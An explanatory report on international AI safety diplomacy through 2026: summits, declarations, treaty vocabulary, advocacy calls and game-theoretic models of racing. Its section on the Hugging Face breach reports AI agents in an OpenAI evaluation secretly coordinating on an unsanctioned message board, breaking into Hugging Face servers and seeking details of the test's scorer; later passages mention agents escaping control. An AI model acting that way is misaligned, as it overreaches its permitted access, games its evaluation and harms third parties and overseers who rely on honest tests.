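# How national governments lead or join international AI safety initiatives

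## What governments coordinate on and where they start

Governments cooperate to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by meeting at summits, funding shared scientific reports, testing AI models in government laboratories and negotiating treaties. This diplomacy began in November 2023 with the first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China have also had their own formal dialogue since September 2026.

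Governments coordinate mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and operating a web browser. A model that led the field last year may be ordinary now. Developers are the companies and laboratories that train frontier models.

### Why one country's law is not enough

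Nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris on 9 November 2026. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, singles out misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using a model to cause harm, especially to break into computer systems or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

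Cyberattacks cross borders most easily, because an attacker in one country can use a model that a company runs in another to attack a hospital in a third. In late November 2026 an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that the attackers had used AI tools, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and the authorities did not yet know who they were. The Prime Minister's Office was more cautious in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), writing only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI.

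People can carry a pathogen across borders, so a country that polices its own laboratories well is still at risk from one that does not. Concern about biological risk rests more on tests and expert judgement than on past events. Loss of control over AI is even harder to tie to one country, because software can run on any server that accepts it. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, warned Burnham in November that AI abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. It said it was highly uncertain about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

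A parliament acting alone can regulate the developers on its territory and the products on its market. It cannot send inspectors to watch a model being trained abroad, order a foreign company to switch a model off, or recall an open-weight model, meaning one whose files the developer has published for anyone to download and run. On cyber tests, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even if a government persuaded every closed developer to block some dangerous use, an open model with similar cyber skills would arrive within the year if the gap holds, and users could remove any safeguards its developer built in.

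### Who has the developers, and what the others have

Frontier AI development is overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, while DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, are Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. Five of the nine companies that signed in Paris come from outside the United States: Black Forest Labs (Germany), Cohere (Canada), Domyn (Italy), Mistral AI (France) and Synthesia (United Kingdom). Few people would rank them level with the leading developers. At a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December 2026, several ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said at the meeting that Europe still had to catch up in advanced models, according to *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* (UA.News, citing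 Politico).

The dependence had practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government issued a directive that blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026). The Forum campaigns for European technological autonomy, so it had a strong incentive to play up the news. But within days, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, discussed a remedy at their summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The proposed "trusted partners" scheme would give other countries access to advanced American models, techpartner.news reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Canada and Norway had started on a different remedy in March, when their ministers agreed to look into working together on frontier models and to reduce their technological dependence,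 according to a joint statement from the Government of Norway (2026).

States without frontier developers can still bargain, most obviously with access to their markets. The European Union can set conditions for any model offered to its roughly 450 million residents, wherever it was trained. But a developer can keep its model out of Europe, and the June directive suggests that the US government can keep models out too.

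Frontier models run on chips that very few firms can make, and some of the most important firms are in neither leading country. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips in Taiwan. Governments recognize how important this capacity is. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes minerals, energy, computing power and chip-making as the "physical backbone" of AI, though its focus is prosperity and economic security.

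Britain has invested heavily in a less obvious asset, testing skill. Its AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to top models. The American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget according to the Associated Press, even though most of the leading developers are in the United States and hardly any are in Britain. But testing skill does not give Britain authority over developers. When Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late November, he asked for transparency and offered the Institute's help.

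The last factor is diplomatic weight, which depends partly on timing and reputation. Britain chairs the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham has presented the country as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Finland and Norway do not chair the G20 and have no frontier AI developer, yet they started the widest joint statement of that autumn.

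### The Hugging Face breach

Much of the urgency of late 2026 goes back to an incident in July, when a large number of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts models and datasets that developers share. An agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions by itself, using software tools. OpenAI was running an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, to measure hacking ability, and had reduced the usual safeguards. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack the platform, and the company had meant to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from each other.

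METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. By 13 July these agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

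OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

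These figures deserve some caution. METR's team spent six days on site, worked from data that OpenAI supplied and left much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although METR said the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The totals are good estimates made with the company's cooperation, not the results of a government-ordered audit.

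The dates may matter more to diplomats than the totals. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not connect its models to the intrusion until 20 July, a day after a security alert about its own systems. It named them the next day, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the developer and the victim had been in rival countries, their governments might have spent those days guessing at each other's intentions.

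The breach also showed a limit to using market access as a lever. OpenAI never planned to release the internal research model that did most of the damage, so a rule about products on sale would not, by itself, have covered it. In Paris four months later, developers accepted that they need working shutdown mechanisms "including during training and internal use".

The breach, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", may have changed the diplomacy. In March, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) had argued that rapid progress towards global governance might become politically possible only in a crisis. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which mentions near the top that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards. The UN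 Security Council met on AI two days later. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China and a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).

The sequence of events suggests that the breach pushed governments to act, but there were other pressures too. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, lists similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, a departing researcher's public warning about human extinction, and calls from company heads to slow down. The G7 had taken up the risks of advanced AI in June, before any of this. The breach seems to have been the strongest of these pressures, and it is certainly the best documented.

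### The legal vocabulary, on one promise

Governments can write down the same promise in several ways, and the differences are easy to miss in a news report. One example is the promise "We will warn other governments when an AI system on our territory causes a serious incident."

A declaration is a joint public statement by leaders. The Paris signatories made something close to one when they committed to information sharing and early warning, and agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. A signatory that kept quiet about an incident would look bad but would have broken no law. Each of these promises is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by a state or company that no law enforces. The September appeal is also a declaration. The Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the appeal creates no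 UN agency or global testing regime, and does not set the level of AI ability at which states would have to act.

If two governments want their promise to work at any hour, their agencies might sign a memorandum of understanding, a written arrangement that sets out who calls whom, about what and how fast. Governments normally use these memoranda when they do not want legal duties, but whether one is binding depends on its wording and the parties' intention, not just its title. A government can also sign one with a company, as the AI Security Institute did with Google DeepMind for joint research.

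A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Negotiators may also call it a convention, a protocol or an agreement. If a treaty requires the warning, a state bound by it breaks international law by failing to give it. A state usually becomes bound in three steps. First, a representative of the state signs the treaty to endorse its text. Under most treaties, the state does not yet have to give the warning at that point, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 requires it not to act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state then ratifies the treaty, which means it formally accepts the duties, in many countries only after a vote in parliament. The duties begin on the date the treaty enters into force.

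Suppose, for example, that the treaty requires five ratifications and thirty leaders sign it. If only four states have ratified a year later, the treaty does not yet oblige any state to warn the others. When a fifth ratifies, the treaty enters into force for those five, but the other twenty-five still have no duty under it. The treaty binds states, not developers, and a government can pass on only what it knows, so each of the five will probably need a domestic law requiring developers to report incidents to it.

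### Leading and joining

A government leads an initiative when it supplies the text, venue, money or staff that the initiative could not do without. It joins one when it signs or takes part in what others have set up.

Drafting a joint appeal is the easiest way for a government to lead, and it gives that government influence over what is proposed. Finland's president Alexander Stubb, who launched the September appeal with Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, would have liked a new body within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He left the question open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN, as the Greek news site enikos.gr relayed from Politico in *AI*. Only a government that drafts the text can make that choice. Hosting a summit takes more organisation, but small states can do it. Barbados hosted one on AI safety on 23 November, where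 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a framework to manage AI risks by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

Funding and staffing cost the most. The latest British budget allocated £500 million to a package that covers frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office does not say how much of this is for testing. Burnham has also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, in support of the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that he wants the G20 to agree in 2027.

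Joining an initiative requires less of a government than leading one. Singapore signed the September appeal, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained in a Facebook post that the risks cross borders, so the safeguards need international cooperation. Canada signed both that appeal and the Paris Declaration. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, as BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

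A government can lead one initiative and join another within weeks. Finland led in September and joined in November. Britain and France were not on the September list but signed in Paris, and three weeks later Britain set out its own plan for the G20. Five of the nine governments on the Paris list had already signed in September: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

### Main initiatives, November 2023 to December 2026

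| Date | Initiative | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | Summit with declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit and Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Summit; voluntary commitments by companies |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opens for signature | Treaty |
| 20–21 November 2024 | First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, San Francisco | Network of government bodies |
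| 29 January 2025 | First *International AI Safety Report* | Scientific report |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Summit with declaration |
| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN resolution |
| December 2025 | The Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Change of name |
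| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Summit with declaration |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 summit, Evian, France | Summit with joint statement |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Declaration |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council meeting on AI | Meeting |
| 25 September 2026 | United States announces AI dialogue and incident channel with China | Bilateral arrangement |
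| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | Declaration with voluntary commitments |
| 23 November 2026 | Summit on AI safety, Barbados | Summit |
| 30 November 2026 | United Kingdom sets out plan for a G20 "Manchester Compact" | Proposal |
| 1 December 2026 | EU ministers call for a global agreement on AI safety | Proposal |

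## Who is asking governments to take the lead, and for what

Scientists, Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and, since September 2026, serving heads of government have publicly asked states to act together on frontier AI. Some want a ban, some want slower development, and others mainly want testing and information sharing. Most of them address governments in general, and only one of the main calls includes a date.

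### Scientists and public figures

Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) in September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. The signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers define red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

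More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. Fifteen signatories have won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Some work in the industry the agreement would restrain, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The politicians are mostly former leaders, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, or sitting legislators, so hardly anyone on the list could commit a state to the agreement.

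The organisers' examples of red lines include bans on AI systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and on systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. But the campaign endorses none of its examples, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked this, pointing out that the details are the hard part. The criticism is fair, although a text with fixed limits would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

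In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The demand is one sentence long and names no government or date. Signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The demand's brevity probably helped such different people agree on it.

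Nobel laureates and other participants in an assembly at the Vatican adopted the Rome Declaration in July 2026. Santos signed this one too, as did Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon who won the Nobel Peace Prize (The Elders, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). The declaration deals with nuclear weapons as much as with AI (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). Its most concrete request is for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons.

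The laureates also address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. They say that no organisation should start a fully automated version of it, and no government should permit one, without the means to monitor and halt it. They also ask governments, companies and international organisations to make a coordinated slowdown possible by setting up shared verification and evaluations. They set no deadline for any of these requests.

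### Heads of AI companies

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told G7 leaders in June 2026 that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up safeguards and that companies should not be left to handle safety alone, SecurityWeek reported. In July, employees addressed the speed of development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier": outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Governments are needed mainly for the third step, and perhaps for the second, since competitors that agree to slow down may break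 competition law.

Amodei was more specific on 23 September, when he, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France had initiated. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) carries his proposals in French. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Next, he wanted evaluation and verification systems that keep up with the technology, so that states can see what frontier models can do and check each other's promises. Last, he proposed common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents that affect global security.

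Some campaigners thought this was too little. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the talk of pacing and coordination but asked every country to act immediately through its own laws. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) wants governments to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make company executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He also wants to halt recursive self-improvement and bar companies from any market whose basic safety requirements they cannot meet. A parliament could adopt most of these measures without negotiating with other countries, although the halt would apply only to developers on its own territory.

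### The leaders' call of 21 September

Governments spoke up next. Canada convened a meeting of ministers on 18 September, and three days later Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, told the newspaper VG that the initiative responded to concerns that people at AI companies had voiced about increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The initiative's origin in those concerns is one reason some people suspect developers of asking for rules that favour them.

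The call contains three requests, each to a different audience. In the first, the leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. A company can test its own models before release, but it cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. The leaders would have to pass domestic laws to do that, and the text does not commit them to doing so.

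Second, the leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This access matters most to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which have no frontier developer and would otherwise depend on what others tell them about a model.

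Third, the leaders ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds (levels of measured ability that trigger an agreed response). A government could fulfil this request by holding a few meetings, and none of the three requests has a deadline.

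The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September has 22 names:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both president and prime minister), Iceland, Latvia and Norway
- **Elsewhere in Europe:** Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and the European Commission
- **Middle East and Central Asia:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
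- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Asia-Pacific and North America:** Australia, Canada and Singapore

Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. News reports give different totals, partly because Finland has two signatures and the Commission is not a country. A Finnish-language press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the official count as 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so either another country had joined or one of the counts is wrong.

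The Finnish list does not include France, the United States, China, Britain, Japan, India, Italy or Poland. ChannelNews suggested that France might be absent because it wanted to launch its own text instead of signing someone else's. The same could be true of Britain, and both countries did put forward their own initiatives in November.

Stubb, the Finnish president, hopes to bring in the United States and China, and argues that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. He and Støre chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), though Støre came close in the press release, saying that development must go at a speed that lets people keep control. Governments that also want to attract AI companies probably found the text easier to sign without such a request.

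Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch. He asked for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September. On the same day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Britain has since moved closer to Norway without signing the call. On 12 November, ministers from the two countries agreed to share good practice in testing and look for ways their initiatives could support each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations.

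### What a diplomat could negotiate

The calls overlap less than their wording suggests. In the table, "prohibition" means a ban on developing a kind of AI, and "red lines" means limits on particular uses or behaviours.

| Call | Prohibition | Slower pace | Red lines | Mandatory testing | New institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Only as possible red lines | No | Yes, by the end of 2026; content left open | Organisers suggest mandatory audits | Organisers suggest an independent body |
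| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Yes, until there is scientific consensus and public support | No | No | No | No |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Only of fully automated self-improvement that nobody can monitor and halt | Yes, coordinated | Treaty on AI in nuclear command | Evaluations, not described as mandatory | Research into options |
| Amodei, September 2026 | No | Yes | Ban on using AI to design biological weapons | Common testing standards | Verification systems; no named body |
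| Leaders' call, September 2026 | No | No | Thresholds mentioned but not set | Yes | States should explore one |
| Aguirre, September 2026 | Halt to recursive self-improvement | Only through the halt | The most dangerous capabilities | Licences before development and release | No |

Diplomats negotiating a request need to know what a state would have to do and how other states could check that it had done it. Incident reporting is the clearest request on both points. The leaders and Amodei both ask for it, and a first agreement would need little more than a definition of a serious incident, a reporting deadline and a contact in each government. States could still hide incidents, but a victim abroad might expose them, as Hugging Face did in July.

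Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is also a specific request, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should stay in control of that decision. The treaty the laureates want would go further and be harder to write, because governments would have to agree on when integration becomes "reckless". Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to design biological weapons has a legal basis in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which already forbids states from developing them. But that convention has no inspectors, and a ban on using AI would be at least as hard to check.

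In their proposal for mandatory testing, the leaders specify when the tests should happen and who should have access, but not which dangers the tests must cover, what result would block a release, or who would decide. Testing before release would also miss internal models, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The requests for a slower pace are much further from a treaty text. The laureates don't say how to measure pace, so a government couldn't tell whether a rival had slowed down. Governments might agree to limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but the declaration doesn't mention it. The laureates' clause on self-improvement covers only "fully-automated" systems, so a developer could claim to be outside it by having one employee approve each step.

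The Statement on Superintelligence would be the hardest to turn into an agreement. Governments would need a test that detects superintelligence before anyone has built it, and a way to decide when scientists have reached broad consensus. A state that wanted to keep the ban permanently could always cite scientists who disagree. The signatories may not mind, since a short public demand can shift opinion long before governments have anything to negotiate.

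### Objections

AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the leaders are focusing on the wrong problem. Its managing director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that society is losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. In his view, a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks, and by holding developers liable. According to the Swiss news site cash.ch, he argued that the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

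Spielkamp is probably right about how long a treaty would take. Supporters can move faster if they go ahead without the great powers. They did this with the ban on anti-personnel mines, which took about fourteen months from the first conference to signature in December 1997, and which the Red Lines organisers cite as a model. But a state that gives up its mines makes its own land safer even if the United States and China keep theirs, whereas an AI treaty without those two countries would leave out most of the leading developers.

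But he may expect too much of existing law. Laws against computer attacks generally require intent. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, defines illegal access as an intentional act. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors would have to argue over whose intent counted. Existing law also helps least in countries without developers. Governments can enforce existing law and act on the leaders' call at the same time, since its first two requests need no treaty, and a country that enforced its own laws strictly would have more experience to bring to the talks.

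China has warned against fearmongering over AI. The warning has some merit, because an alarming appeal can make a government look as if it wants to hold a rival back. Stubb seems aware of this danger. He said that he and Støre do not take a doomsday view, and he named more limited worries, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks by AI agents. But the organisers have not avoided dramatic language entirely, since the Finnish press release repeats Guterres' description of uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks to humanity.

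The worry about extreme risks extends beyond the West. Besides Z.ai, the signatories of the Red Lines call include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. The campaign also counts China's premier, Li Qiang, among the political leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, though this is its own reading of his position.

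Some researchers doubt that the worst dangers are close or even real. Norwegian AI researchers disagreed about the risks when the call came out. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would prohibit something that today's methods cannot produce, and might discourage useful research.

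This doubt is a much weaker argument against tests and incident reports. AI agents without human-level intelligence have already broken into a company's servers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist well known for criticising language models, signed the Red Lines call, so a person can doubt the technology's prospects and still want limits on it. Tests would also produce evidence on the question that divides the researchers, and little would be lost if the sceptics turn out to be right.

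### The Red Lines deadline

By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the Red Lines signatories wanted by the end of the year. To reach it, the organisers had suggested that the UN's scientific panel on AI publish a brief on red lines and that states endorse the first few at the Delhi summit in February. A UN dialogue in Geneva in July would then collect a clear and verifiable set of red lines. By December either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would open talks on a binding treaty.

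The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, seven months after the summit that a brief was supposed to prepare for. In its account of progress up to mid-2026, the campaign lists six workshops in five countries, contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and a working group at UNESCO. It lists no red line that governments adopted in response to the call. The understanding between the United States and China on nuclear weapons predates the campaign.

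The Paris Declaration of 9 November is the nearest substitute for a common set of prohibitions. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants wrote of a "common responsibility" to build safe AI. The developers' promise to have working shutdown mechanisms resembles the organisers' example of a ban on systems that people cannot switch off. But only a few companies made this promise, and it is voluntary. The French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which falls short of common prohibitions.

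The declaration does not meet the organisers' more modest goal either, since its signatories did not open treaty talks.

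## Choosing a form of cooperation

How a government should cooperate on AI safety depends on why countries aren't already managing the risk well by themselves. They may lack knowledge, use incompatible standards, misread each other's actions or have an incentive to race. A form of cooperation that solves one of these problems can be useless for another. For example, a hotline between capitals can help governments avoid misreading each other, but it doesn't help them learn how dangerous a model is.

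### Four problems and a form for each

Many governments depend on others to assess the dangers of frontier AI, and those others may have products to sell or developers to protect. A scientific panel can provide a source that rival governments also accept. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a panel like the one that assesses climate science for the UN, but expected it to struggle with limited research and political pressure. The UN's panel on AI will also need outside help. When its first brief was published in September, Guterres invited people from frontier developers and testing institutes to contribute, according to Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

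Incompatible standards are a different problem. Suppose two testing institutes measure the same model's hacking ability, but one gives the model an hour and the other gives it two days, and they reach opposite verdicts. Both would gain from a shared method, and neither would gain by dropping it later, although each would probably prefer its own method. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classifies standard-setting as one. Technical staff can usually settle such questions through a network of testing institutes, without penalties or ratification.

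Rival governments can also misread an accident such as the July breach as an attack. A direct channel lets one government quickly tell the other what happened. Báo Thanh Hóa reported in *Na Uy và Phần Lan đề xuất thành lập cơ chế* that the United States and China have made an emergency line a priority and plan joint procedures for AI agents that escape control. Such a channel needs only two governments, and more might slow it down.

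The incentive to race is the hardest problem because good information and communication may not remove it. Two governments can agree about the dangers, run the same tests and talk every week, and still push their developers to go faster because each expects the other to. They may need a binding limit on what developers can do, with a way for each government to verify that the other is complying.

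### The race as a game

A simple game shows why. States A and B each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains its developers, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A declaration wouldn't help by itself, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

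Suppose the two states sign an agreement with inspections. Inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, and a state caught cheating loses *F*, perhaps through sanctions or the loss of its chip supply. If the other state complies, a state can expect 4 − *pF* from cheating and 3 from complying, so it gains nothing by cheating when *pF* is at least 1. If *F* is 2, inspectors need at least a 50% chance of detecting cheating. If *F* is 4, 25% is enough. If *F* is less than 1, even perfect inspections won't deter cheating, because the penalty is smaller than the gain.

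Negotiators can make up for weak inspections with heavier penalties, as long as each side believes the other would impose them. But penalties may not help once trust has collapsed. If they apply only when one state cheats while the other complies, a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds the same weakness in a model that adds time and the cost of monitoring. In this model, two countries can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. But both keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. The pause can be sustained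 for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start.

The exact dates mean little because they depend on Gan's assumptions, including a six-month gap between the countries and computing power that doubles every six months, but the direction of the trend matters more. In the simple game, a shorter response time would reduce *F*, because the victim could do less about the cheating. If *F* fell from 2 to 1.25, inspectors would have to raise their detection rate from 50% to 80%. An agreement that works when leaders sign it may therefore need stronger inspections every year.

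Different payoffs produce a different problem:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers restraint if B restrains, because 4 is better than 3. It races only if it expects B to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may run off after a hare. Neither state wants to cheat, but either may fear that the other will.

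In a stag hunt, two governments will cooperate if each is confident enough that the other will. If A thinks B will choose restraint with probability *q*, A expects 4*q* from restraint and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it chooses restraint when *q* is at least two-thirds. Site visits and shared data that raised A's confidence from 50% to 70% would therefore lead it to choose restraint, even without a penalty for racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same measures wouldn't change A's decision unless they also reduced its payoff from cheating.

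### Which game AI resembles

People who favour racing usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race this way because states care about their strength relative to rivals. A state that slows down for safety loses ground immediately, while the danger from an uncontrolled AI lies in the future. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has warned that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage, and has pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to invest over $53 billion toward superintelligence.

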